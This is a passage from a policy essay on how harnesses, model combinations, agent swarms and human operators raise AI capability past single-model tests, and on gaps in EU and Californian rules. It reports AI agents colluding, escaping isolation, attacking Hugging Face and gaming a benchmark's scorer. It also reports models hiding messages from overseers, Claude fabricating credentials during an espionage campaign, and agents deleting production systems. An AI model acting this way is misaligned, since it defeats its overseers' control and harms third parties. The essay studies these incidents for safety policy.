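| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The usually quoted scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, come from the best run in each harness, and those runs used different effort settings. When both harnesses use the same setting, the gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. The better harness also cost less at every setting, so its higher scores did not come from using more computation.

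OpenAI had found the same effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again every time. Once the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, with a sixth of the output. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support this explanation.

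Whether the Adapter added ability depends partly on the baseline. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and runs them that way in its products, so one could equally say that the Standard harness took ability away. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a fair comparison between companies, and believes a truly general AI should manage without special help. The Standard harness is reasonable for ranking models, but it would be a bad choice for a safety test because an attacker can switch on the same two settings.

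The results also show how easily people credit a harness's contribution to the model. On the games that ARC Prize keeps private, Sol scored 7.8 per cent in the Standard harness and Astra scored at best 62.7, so the better model added about 55 points in the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the comparison that spread, which TNW had also printed, was between Sol's 7.8 and the 99.9 that Astra scored in a different harness.

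### Systems that beat their components

Systems can also score highly with models that their builders did not develop. ARC-AGI-2, the previous benchmark in the series, consists of puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule. The solver has two guesses at applying the rule to a new grid. In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, the independent researcher Land (2026) describes a system that scored 72.9 per cent on the benchmark's official non-public puzzles in February 2026, the highest verified score at the time.

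For each puzzle, the system collects up to 29 attempts. In some, the model works from the grids as text, in some it works from slightly distorted pictures of them, and in some it writes a program that transforms one grid into the other. GPT-5.2 makes 21 attempts, Gemini 3 makes seven and Claude Opus 4.5 makes one. Three further copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the reasoning side by side and choose the final two answers.

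Alone, GPT-5.2 scored 52.9 per cent at its highest reasoning setting and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6. Land's summary lists 54.0 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro as a standalone model, but in his table that score belongs to a system built by another company, Poetiq, and Gemini 3 Pro alone has no entry. Land's system scored 20 points higher than GPT-5.2, the better of the two components with a known standalone score. It cost $38.99 a puzzle, about twenty times GPT-5.2's $1.90.

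The way Land used the computation seems to have mattered, since money alone doesn't explain the result. GPT-5.2 Pro, OpenAI's own heavier version, cost eight times as much as GPT-5.2 and scored only 1.3 points higher. Land's system may have done better perhaps because different methods solved different public puzzles. In one puzzle, seven of ten picture-based attempts were right and none of the eleven programs were, while only programs solved another. Using judges instead of taking the most common answers gained 7 of the 167 test grids, and letting the judges compose new answers gained one more. The system solved 128 altogether, so taking the most common answers would have solved about 120, or 72 per cent. Most of the improvement apparently came from making many varied attempts, which is closer to inference gain than to clever design. This division is approximate because Land could not afford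 to rerun the system with parts removed, at about $2,400 a run.

Nine days after ARC Prize announced Land's score, an updated version of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think beat it. Systems like Land's are often overtaken this way, which supports the view that the model's developer soon catches up. But Deep Think also relies on expensive inference. Its earlier preview cost $77.16 a puzzle, twice as much as Land's system, and scored 45.1 per cent. Deep Think's success shows that a company can sell as one product what an outsider had to assemble, but it is only weak evidence that a model run cheaply had become as good as Land's system.

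Google's AI co-mathematician is a more elaborate system built on a single family of models. A coordinating agent divides a mathematical problem among other agents that search the literature, write programs or attempt proofs, and reviewing agents send faulty work back. Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues (2026) report in *AI co-mathematician* that the system solved 23 of 48 problems (48 per cent) on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark. Its base model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 19 per cent. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, entered the problems itself, and Google's developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work on them.

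The test conditions were not quite equal, because Epoch's usual harness gives a model a Python interpreter and a fixed allowance of tokens, while the co-mathematician had no token limit and up to 48 hours for each problem. Nobody gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the same computation in a simple loop, so the 29-point difference combines inference gain and systems gain in unknown proportions. Zheng and colleagues do give some evidence that the scaffold itself mattered. On one problem from a separate set, the system turned a question about geometric tilings into a logic puzzle and wrote code to solve it with a standard program. The base model could run code but had no good way to develop a larger program over many steps, and it attempted a much harder theoretical proof instead.

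### Controlled comparisons of scaffolds

Land and Google tried to build the best system they could. Other experiments compare several existing general-purpose scaffolds on the same model, and often find very little difference between them.

METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI agents, compared its own fairly simple scaffolds with two commercial ones that their developers had put a great deal of effort into, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It measured the length of task, in human working time, that an agent could complete with a 50 per cent success rate. To check whether the differences could be due to chance, it redrew the results at random many times and counted how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7 per cent of these draws with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex in 14.5 per cent with GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant.

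*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports a similar result for two models, three open-source harnesses and 50 programming tasks. The same model's pass rate differed between harnesses by 0 to 8 percentage points, and all but the largest differences were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Each task is worth two points, so an experiment of this size can easily miss a small effect. The number of tokens used per solved task varied far more, by up to a factor of 40.

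Continued work on a single scaffold doesn't guarantee progress either. Vaughan (2026) describes a study that ran 35 successive releases of a coding agent, Qwen Code, with the same model. The share of tasks the agent solved varied between 23 and 39 per cent, with no significant upward trend.

Other comparisons find very large differences. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results from HAL, a public leaderboard for agents, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68 per cent in one scaffold and 34 in another, and GPT-5 scored 46 and 12. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a test of three scaffolds and five models on GAIA, a benchmark of everyday research tasks, in which the same model's score differed by up to 28 points between scaffolds. The experimenter had registered the plan in advance, which makes selective reporting a less likely explanation. In *SpatialBench* (2025),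 a test of data analysis in biology, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 38.4 per cent in a basic harness, 48.1 in Claude Code and 61.7 in a harness called Latch. The gains were largest on tasks that needed many steps.

Some of these differences come more from a badly fitted scaffold than from a good one. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) describes a study in which one model's scores spanned 27.4 points across five harnesses. One of the harnesses scored 19.1 per cent when the researchers had connected it minimally to the benchmark, and 73.4 per cent once they had connected it fully. Adding features can also lower performance. In one company's test, cutting an agent's tools from fifteen to two raised its success rate from 80 to 100 per cent.

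*What Does a Harness Buy?* also reports its own test of harnesses on 45 hard tasks, where its authors expected the choice of harness to matter most. No harness was consistently best. Some pairings of model and harness did noticeably better than others, but a harness that helped one model could hold back another. In Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark the paper cites, changing the harness moved the score by at most 4.9 points, while changing the model moved it by 16.8, though most of these results came from single runs.

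The null results and the large ones are compatible. Swapping one competent general-purpose scaffold for another seems to change little, at least in programming, where developers have had years to refine them. Replacing a poorly matched scaffold with a well-matched one can add tens of points, as can using one designed for work that general-purpose scaffolds handle badly. If a tester tries two or three popular scaffolds and finds no difference, that is useful evidence about what ordinary customers can get from the model, but weaker evidence about what a specialist could get by building a scaffold for one purpose.

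### Do the gains fade as models improve?

There is decent evidence that scaffolds add less to newer models in programming. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects results on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs. Depending on the scaffold, scores ranged from 23.2 to 38.8 per cent with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and from 33.6 to 53.6 per cent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 together, the range was only 73.2 to 77.6 per cent, and some of that comes from the difference between the two models. Opus 4.5 scored 76.8 per cent in a scaffold of about a hundred lines of code and 77.6 per cent in a far richer one. Replacing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Opus 4.5 in the hundred-line scaffold added 24 points.

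Scaffolds probably make less difference to newer models' scores because these models do for themselves what scaffolds once did for them. For example, a scaffold that prompts a model to plan its work and check its answers helps less once training has made the model do both. Scores near the top of a test also have less room to differ, but that can't fully explain the smaller differences when nearly a quarter of the tasks remain unsolved.

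Land also expects the gap between his system and its best component to narrow, though he thinks the method would still raise the scores of stronger models. On FrontierMath, four months of model development did more to raise scores than Google's system of agents, the co-mathematician. The system's 48 per cent was a record in May 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September, reports 98 per cent for the new model on the same tier, although Epoch had corrected the problem set in between.

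Goemans and colleagues accept part of this. They think that simple additions, such as a basic tool, add less as models become more broadly competent. But they expect complex arrangements, with many steps and extensive access to tools, to add more, because only a strong model can work through them without losing track. Davidson and colleagues had noticed something similar in older models. Step-by-step prompting helped large models more than small ones, and small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use their tools.

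Recent results don't settle whether scaffolds matter less as models improve. HAL found 34-point gaps with models from the second half of 2025, well after scaffolds had supposedly stopped mattering, but it was comparing a specialised scaffold with a general one. The difference between ARC-AGI-3's two harnesses was 25 points for Sol and 36 for the more capable Astra at the same effort setting, but on different sets of games. Any particular scaffold does seem to become less useful for a task as models learn to do it, but people then build new scaffolds for harder tasks.

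If so, a good system gives its builder a lead of some months over the best model alone. Land's lead was short even counting from December 2025, when he submitted the system. A few months may hardly matter to a programming business, but they could matter a good deal to a developer that plans to have safeguards ready by the time its next model crosses a threshold, if someone has already crossed it with a system built on the current model.

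Goemans and colleagues also consider the objection that only the best models may be able to make use of an elaborate system. If so, whoever controls those models also controls the systems, and rules about the largest training runs still cover nearly everything that matters. The best-known demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. Land's system, which consists of three leading companies' models, fits this pattern, as does the co-mathematician.

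They reply that danger doesn't depend only on the best AI. As cheaper and openly available models improve, more people can reach any fixed level of ability with some extra computation or a borrowed scaffold. They point out that DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. This seems right, and it matters most for abilities that remain dangerous after better models have appeared. A known type of biological weapon doesn't become safer because the newest model could design a deadlier one. But the reply makes an important concession, that the systems that first reach a new level of ability have mostly contained a frontier model.

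### From benchmark scores to dangerous ability

None of the comparisons above measured whether a system could help someone cause a disaster. How much they reveal about that depends largely on how easy it is to tell a successful attempt from a failed one.

Much of the gain in Land's system came from producing many answers and choosing among them. This works if the choice is fairly reliable, which it wasn't always, even for small coloured grids. In 17 of the 167 cases, at least one attempt was right but the judges picked a different answer. In the co-mathematician, an agent that couldn't repair a flawed proof sometimes kept rewriting it until the reviewing agents could no longer find the flaw.

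An attacker trying to break into a computer can often see within seconds whether the attack worked, which is a much better check than a model's opinion, and can then try again. Gains from repeated attempts and better tools are therefore likely to carry over to cyberattacks, and Big Sleep's discovery of a real vulnerability is direct evidence that a system can help with at least one part of them. Each attempt to grow a pathogen, by contrast, may take weeks and use up materials, and no judging model can tell from a written protocol whether the culture will survive. A system could still help by finding the right paper or correcting a mistake in a procedure, but a 20-point gain on puzzles is very poor evidence of how much it would help.

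The games in ARC-AGI-3 are even further from such work. ARC Prize acknowledges that they have fixed rules and definite goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world. A person trying to misuse AI has to deal with incomplete information and with people who may be trying to stop them.

The direct tests that Davidson and colleagues review are old, but they show that results can be mixed. Researchers connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment, creating a system that could plan chemical experiments and synthesise several substances, which no language model could do alone. Another group built agents from models and gave them tasks that an AI would need to master to copy itself and survive without human help. The scaffolding let the models act, but not well. The agents could search a computer's files for a password, but none managed to create a Bitcoin wallet. One agent researched a person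 online and wrote them a personalised phishing email, but made several critical mistakes.

Average scores are also a poor guide to whether a system crosses a capability threshold. A scaffold may add 40 points on an easy test without helping a model complete an attack from start to finish, while one that adds only two points on average could get the model past the one step where every earlier attempt had failed. For this reason, Goemans and colleagues call for research on how inference, systems and assets affect whether AI crosses a dangerous threshold, rather than how they affect scores in general.

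Pass rates can also hide differences in cost. In the comparison of open-source harnesses, the same model solved about the same share of tasks in different harnesses, but used up to forty times as many tokens per success in one as in another. In a safety report that gave only pass rates, those systems would look equally capable, though the cheaper one could be far more useful to someone with a few thousand dollars and a long list of targets.

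## Several models, many agents and human operators combined

Suppose a harmful task has two steps, X and Y. Model A succeeds at X 90 per cent of the time and at Y 10 per cent of the time, and model B has the reverse figures. If success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at the other, either model alone completes the task in 0.9 × 0.1 = 9 per cent of attempts. If A does X and B does Y, they complete it in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent.

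Suppose both developers require stronger safeguards for any model that completes the task more than half the time. Each could test its own model and correctly find that it falls far below this threshold, even though the two models used together, which neither developer has tested, are far above it.

The same reasoning works for any number of models and steps. If *p*(*m*, *i*) is the chance that model *m* completes step *i*, then

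best single model = the highest value, for any one *m*, of *p*(*m*, 1) × *p*(*m*, 2) × …

best combination = (highest *p* for step 1) × (highest *p* for step 2) × …

The best combination of models can't do worse than the best single model, because whoever assembles it could use that model for every step. If one model is best at every step, mixing models adds nothing. Combinations are therefore most worrying when models have different strengths, or when one refuses a step that another will attempt, since refusal lowers a model's score on a step just as inability does.

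*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found that people could misuse several models of the time together, even when each model was safe individually.

A correct test result can also go out of date without any change to the model. If A's developer tests it in January and another company releases B in March, A becomes part of a dangerous pair. It is hard to say which company caused this. Adding either model to a world that already has the other raises the success rate by 72 points, so whichever company releases second appears responsible for the whole increase.

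### What the example assumes

The example requires steps that different models can do separately. A finished file is easy to pass from one model to another, but a half-finished investigation is harder to hand over, because the handover must include what the first model has already ruled out. If the handover works only some of the time, the pair's 81 per cent falls in proportion. The pair drops below the 50 per cent threshold once fewer than about 62 per cent of handovers work. If only about 11 per cent work, the pair does no better than a single model.

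With only two steps, the verdict is the same whether or not errors are independent. A model that succeeds at Y 10 per cent of the time can't complete the whole task more often than that. The pair fails at X in 10 per cent of attempts and at Y in 10 per cent, so it completes the task in at least 80 per cent. Independence matters a great deal in a task with ten steps, each with a 90 per cent success rate. The system would complete 35 per cent of attempts if the errors were independent, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 90 per cent, depending on how the errors are related.

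Someone also has to give each step to the right model. Assigning the steps at random gives a success rate of 25 per cent, and assigning them the wrong way round gives 1 per cent. To pass 50 per cent, the person has to choose correctly about three times in four. But if failure has only minor consequences and success is easy to recognise, they can try all four possible assignments, and at least one will work about 84 per cent of the time.

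The example also allows only one attempt. With eight independent attempts, A alone would succeed at least once 53 per cent of the time, so a tester who allowed eight would have put both models above the threshold without considering the pair. Thorough tests of single models can therefore catch some dangerous combinations by accident. They won't catch a combination in which A fails at Y for the same reason every time, because B can help A with Y but more attempts can't.

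A tester could also record the score for each step, much as OpenAI's biology tests cover separate stages of making a weapon. This would reveal A's 90 per cent at X. But it would be hard to know how to respond, because if X is ordinary programming, nearly every useful model would form a dangerous pair with some other model.

### Many copies of one model

Copies of one model have the same strengths, so dividing the steps among them gains nothing under the formula above. A large group of copies can still gain if every copy can use what any one of them discovers.

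Suppose a task requires three discoveries, and a single agent has a 0.5 per cent chance of making each. It will make all three about once in 8 million attempts. If 700 agents work in isolation, the chance that any of them makes all three is still only about 1 in 11,000. If they can read each other's results, the group needs just one agent to make each discovery, and its chance of success is

(1 − 0.995⁷⁰⁰)³ ≈ 91 per cent

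This again assumes independent errors. Copies of a model tend to fail in similar ways, so the real gain would be smaller. If they all failed in exactly the same way, there would be no gain.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents that OpenAI was testing pooled their work and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent tries to exploit a particular vulnerability in its own target program. OpenAI intended to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. About 700 joined the attack. Around 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a single internal research model, and around 5 per cent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

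Many of the tasks were impossible by accident. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets can't be exploited through the intended vulnerability. Agents with impossible tasks looked for other ways to get a passing score, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

Agents were assessed individually, each with its own task and score, but they acted as a group of hundreds with something like a division of labour, and no individual score would have measured what the group could do. One coordinating agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and in a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that came from it directly or through others. When one agent found a way into Hugging Face and posted it, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board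 for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in.

METR argues that the group of agents reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. For instance, some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information that only the others could use. But METR also says it is hard to tell how difficult these milestones were, or how much the coordination helped the agents rather than distracting them. The agents had not found a general way to cheat the scoring by the end of the period METR studied.

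Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce answers that would pass. They didn't rely on these answers because they assumed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. According to METR, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so hundreds of agents spent days trying to get round an obstacle that didn't exist. The board may have spread this mistaken assumption as efficiently as it spread discoveries.

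METR had six days at OpenAI to review about 1,300 very long transcripts, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, for most of the reading. It warns that the model's summaries may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

Despite the incident, the model may still be the right thing to examine. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the software that earlier agents were using to communicate, which erased their messages. By 8 July, newly launched agents were communicating again. One researcher told METR that the agents' training had included collaborating with other agents in certain cases, which might explain this. The tendency to seek out and help other agents seems to belong to the model, so testing the model could reveal it, but only if the test included several agents that could reach each other.

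OpenAI had switched off Sol's cyber filters, an ordinary product safeguard, for the evaluation. METR did not investigate whether the filters would have prevented the attack, but thinks they would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

### People directing models

In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and describes as sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group directed many instances of Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

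Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the move from surveying a network to attacking it, and decided what data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

Those figures measure effort, and a small share of the effort can decide whether an operation succeeds. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, such as login details that didn't work, so the group had to check its claims. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Claude was good at the laborious step in the earlier example but bad at judging its own results, so people did the judging. A tester who ran Claude without an expert's help would have tested a weaker system than the one the group used.

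Anthropic wrote in a shorter announcement that systematic evaluations had already shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months. It had expected them to keep improving, but was struck by how quickly they did so at scale. Those evaluations apparently concerned AI models, though Anthropic doesn't say what tests the model that GTG-1002 used had passed before release. The attacks were carried out by an organisation that combined human operators, many instances of Claude, mostly standard open-source tools, and custom software that connected them and kept track of each attack.

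That software divided the work into tasks that each looked legitimate on their own. The sustained pattern of activity eventually led to detection, and Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it identified them.

The case gives some support to the view that most duties should stay with the model's developer. Anthropic could see the pattern because it had access to what every instance of Claude was doing, while each victim saw only its own network. But Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how people use Claude. If the group had given some of the tasks to another company's model, Anthropic would have seen only part of the pattern. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, the developer would probably have seen nothing.

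Capability thresholds treat human help inconsistently. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons includes the help of a well-funded team, while OpenAI, in arguing that Astra belonged at the Critical level, stressed what the model could do without human direction. Read literally, OpenAI's standard would exclude a system that needed ten minutes of a person's attention every four hours, even if it could do just as much harm.

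### Miscoordination and collusion

A group of agents can also cause harm that none of its members would cause alone, even when every member is capable and none has a malicious operator. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three problems: *miscoordination*, in which agents with the same goal fail to work together; conflict between agents with different goals; and *collusion*, which is unwanted cooperation between AI systems.

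In a small driving experiment on miscoordination, researchers trained one version of GPT-3.5 to move right for emergency vehicles, as American drivers do, and another to move left, following an Indian convention. When the two versions shared a road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Versions without this training failed in 2 of 40. Each specialised version was following a good rule, so a test of either one among cars with the same training would probably have found nothing wrong.

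Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI gets better at communicating, except where there is no time to communicate or doing so takes too many resources. The Hugging Face incident suggests that communication only partly solves the problem. METR found that the agents had developed rules for vetoing one another's plans, but one agent allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when nobody replied. A different agent accidentally impersonated another, and some of the agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically.

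Collusion doesn't require advanced AI or any intention to collude. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing software widely in 2017. According to research that Hammond and colleagues cite, profit margins rose by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors, and by 9 per cent in non-monopoly markets generally. They think this strongly suggests that the programs had learned to keep prices high together. An inspector who examined one of these programs would have missed the harm to drivers, because it was visible only in the market as a whole. The program itself was setting profitable prices, as its owner wanted.

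For AI safety, the more worrying form of collusion is between a model and its overseer. In another experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4 passed a hidden message to another model 26 per cent of the time without an equally capable overseer noticing. GPT-3.5 succeeded 18 per cent of the time, and the much older GPT-2 showed no ability to do it. The rates rose when the communicating models shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked. Better models may therefore reduce miscoordination but make collusion easier.

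A checker can fail without any collusion if it overlooks the same errors as the model it checks. Suppose the bank's repair agent writes a harmful correction 10 per cent of the time, and a second model misses 10 per cent of the harmful corrections it sees. If the checker's misses are unrelated to the agent's mistakes, 1 per cent of all corrections are harmful and get through. If the checker is a copy of the agent's own model and overlooks whatever the agent overlooked, the figure could approach 10 per cent. Nearly all of the protection in this example comes from the checker's independence, which made little difference to the pair doing X and Y.

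Goemans and colleagues describe the same problem on a larger scale. If one or a few models become dominant, a subtle flaw in one of them will appear almost everywhere, and failures could spread between agents that depend on each other, as in financial markets. They think widespread use can also produce a "collective capability" that nobody could predict from the model.

Hammond and colleagues have a related category, *emergent agency*, for groups with abilities or goals that none of their members has. They compare it to termites, which can build a mound together but not alone. In February 2025 they called the subject quite speculative and knew of no example among advanced AI agents. The Hugging Face attack is a plausible first example of an emergent ability, though METR has doubts about how much the coordination achieved. It is a weaker example of an emergent goal, since the agents were already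 trying to get a passing score before they found one another. It fits the definition of collusion much better, because the agents cooperated to cheat OpenAI's test when OpenAI had intended them to work separately.

Hammond and colleagues complained that developers test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will increasingly interact in use. Researchers have since worked on auditing groups of agents. *Colosseum* (2026), for example, concerns collusion among agents that are supposed to cooperate. Large groups are hard to test because a test with five agents may not reveal what 1,200 would do, and running many instances of a leading model in a realistic setting is expensive. Studying a group afterwards is expensive too. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, to investigate this one incident.

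## Do assembled systems escape the rules?

An assembled system is one whose abilities depend substantially on how someone combined its parts. The worry that present rules miss such systems rests on a short argument:

1. Rules on catastrophic risk take effect because of some property of a single model.
2. People can assemble a dangerous system without changing that property in any of the models they use.
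3. Whoever assembles the system often has no duty to assess it for catastrophic risk.
4. So some dangerous systems go unassessed.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow. The second step is only that people *can* assemble such a system, while the conclusion is that dangerous systems exist and nobody has assessed them. The argument also leaves out the company that trained the model, which may have tested something very like the finished system before any customer built it. If we add that the models' developers have no duty either, it does follow that someone could assemble a dangerous system without anyone having to look for the danger. That would still be a serious fault in rules meant to work before a disaster, but whether it is true depends a good deal on who assembles the system and which models they use.

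### Rules that look beyond training compute

California's SB 53 seems to fit the first step well, since it imposes no duties until a company trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. Gardhouse and colleagues instead describe the Californian and New York laws as moving the trigger from the technical artefact towards the developer, and they worry that this leaves out capable agents from smaller companies. They are right about that, but both laws also leave out a very large company if none of its models has crossed the compute threshold.

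The EU AI Act is a better counterexample, because the European Commission can designate models that fall below the compute threshold. The criteria include a model's test results, access to tools, number of users and scalability. A fairly small model could in principle qualify because many agents depend on it.

Designation becomes harder with time, however, because models are judged against the most advanced ones available. Suppose a leading model in 2026 can help someone shut down a power grid, and by 2029 a developer can get the same ability from a model trained with 10^24 operations. The later model is just as dangerous, but it is far less advanced than the leading models of 2029, so the Commission would have trouble designating it for its capabilities. The Commission could point to the model's impact instead, but a dangerous model may not be widely used.

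The Commission can also designate a model only if it is *general-purpose*. It is unclear whether ESM3, a model specialised in protein biology, qualifies, because the Commission's guidelines refer to models that generate language, images or video. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) suggests that the Commission read "generality" broadly enough to include a wide range of tasks within one science, and then designate ESM3. Alternatively, the Commission could drop the language requirement from its guidelines, which it can do alone because they aren't binding. Unless it does either, someone could build a system from a modest general-purpose model and a powerful scientific one, and neither model would count as a systemic risk.

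Finally, someone at the Commission has to notice the model. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025, across six units whose work also includes robotics and AI for social good. By comparison, METR employed 30 people to work almost entirely on the risks of leading models acting as agents.

### Creating an ability or revealing it

Someone who thinks the model is the right unit might deny that assembling a system creates any danger. If a model's ability is the highest score of any system built on it, then a scaffold only reveals what the model could already do. On this view, the model inside Google's Big Sleep could always find an unknown software flaw, and people discovered this by adding the debugger.

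Whether assembled systems escape the rules is largely a matter of how a model's capabilities are defined. If they include whatever a system containing the model can do, the definition gives absurd results once a system contains several models. A weak model connected to GPT-6 Astra would count as having Astra's abilities, because the combined system can do whatever Astra can. Avoiding this would require working out how much each model contributed, and there may be no sensible answer when each does a step that the other is bad at.

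The argument about assembled systems requires only that the danger can increase while the facts that the rules depend on stay the same, even if assembly creates no new ability. Writing a scaffold doesn't change how much computation went into training the model or what the developer's published test report says.

A better reason for doubt is that nobody seems to have published a test in which a system crossed a catastrophic threshold even though every model in it, fairly tested, fell below it. But the elements of such a case already exist. Goemans and colleagues point out that although a model developer built Big Sleep, several outside groups have also built systems that find software vulnerabilities automatically, some with few resources.

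They add that a missed ability can become more dangerous even if testers get no worse at finding abilities. Suppose customers' systems always score 10 points higher than the developer measures, and a score of 50 is dangerous. If the developer measures 20, customers reach 30 and the error is harmless. If it measures 45, customers reach 55, and the developer misses that the threshold has been crossed.

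### What an assembler already owes

Software firms and criminal gangs can both assemble dangerous systems, but the lack of a duty to assess those systems matters mainly for firms, because gangs would ignore one. A firm's system can do harm that the firm never intended. Gardhouse and Oueslati describe two accidents of this kind. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment, which caused a 13-hour outage in one region of Amazon's cloud service. Two months later, an agent running on OpenClaw, a freely available agent program, published an article attacking a volunteer who had rejected its software contribution. Neither accident was close to a catastrophe, but both agents had enough access to do harm that nobody had asked for.

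Such a firm still has legal duties. Goemans and colleagues note that product liability, negligence, data protection and industry-specific rules often already make a system's provider responsible for its risks. Nannini and colleagues argue that EU law in principle addresses the risks of agents, including those from calling tools and planning over many steps. If an agent counts as high-risk, its provider will have to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. National authorities can also evaluate an AI system that presents a risk. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, these authorities can, among other things, inspect a company's premises without notice, reverse-engineer samples of its product and, in some cases, have the product withdrawn.

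These are real constraints, but few of them require a firm to find out in advance whether its agent could cause a disaster. Liability gives firms an incentive to find out, but the incentive is weakest where the possible damage is greatest. Suppose a firm has $5 million in assets, and a $200,000 test would reduce the chance of a $1 billion accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. The test is worth about $900,000 to society. But the firm can't lose more than it owns, so the test is worth only about $4,500 to the firm, which has no financial reason to run it. The authorities can also do little until somebody tells them about the agent.

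Officials' statements that the Act covers agents don't settle the matter either. *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in April that agents were mainly covered as such systems, while the AI Office was still assessing the new risks. A general-purpose AI *system* is built on a general-purpose model and can serve several purposes. Providing such a system doesn't in itself oblige a company to assess catastrophic risk, as providing a systemic-risk *model* does.

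The companies that make an agent's tools may have even fewer duties. Gardhouse and colleagues note that a toolmaker is often the provider of neither a model nor a system under the Act. If the agent is high-risk, its provider is supposed to secure the necessary cooperation from the toolmaker by contract. The AI Office may publish template contract terms, but nobody has to use them. The maker of a powerful debugger could therefore greatly extend what an agent can do without any direct duty to consider the result.

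### Five systems under three sets of rules

The table shows who must assess what in particular cases. Its hypothetical large developer has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, earns more than $500 million a year, and sells the model in California and the EU. The developer runs its own agent, lets other firms' software send requests to the model on its servers through an API, and uses the model in a research system that only its staff can reach. The forty small models are the 30-billion-parameter ones described earlier, each trained with 2.7 × 10^24 operations. The open-weight model, which anyone can download, took 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train.

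"Covered" means whoever assembles the system must assess catastrophic risk from it or from the model inside it. "Indirect" means only the model's developer must do so. "Not covered" means nobody has to. The last column describes OpenAI's and Anthropic's published frameworks.

| System | European Union | California | Developers' frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's own agent | Covered. Trigger: model above 10^25. Assessed: the model, including with tools. Duty-bearer: the developer. Articles 51 and 55 | Covered. Trigger: model above 10^26, then revenue. Assessed: the model. Duty-bearer: the developer. Section 22757.12(a) and (c) | Covered. Trigger: a planned release, or a scheduled report. Assessed: the model, with tools. Duty-bearer: the developer. OpenAI's list of covered deployments; Anthropic's risk reports |
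| Another firm's agent, using the model through an API | Indirect. Trigger, object and duty-bearer as above. Article 55. The firm has separate duties if its agent is high-risk (Articles 6 and 9) | Indirect. Trigger, object and duty-bearer as above. Sections 22757.11(e) and 22757.12 | Indirect. Trigger: the model's release, or better elicitation. Assessed: the model. Duty-bearer: the developer. OpenAI's promise to reassess "as needed"; Anthropic's risk reports |
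| Forty small models run together | Not covered, unless the Commission designates one of them. No trigger met, object or duty-bearer. Article 51 | Not covered. No trigger met, object or duty-bearer. Section 22757.11(h) and (i) | Usually not covered. If OpenAI built it, trigger: a substantial extension of what AI can do; assessed: the system; duty-bearer: OpenAI. OpenAI's rule on agentic systems |
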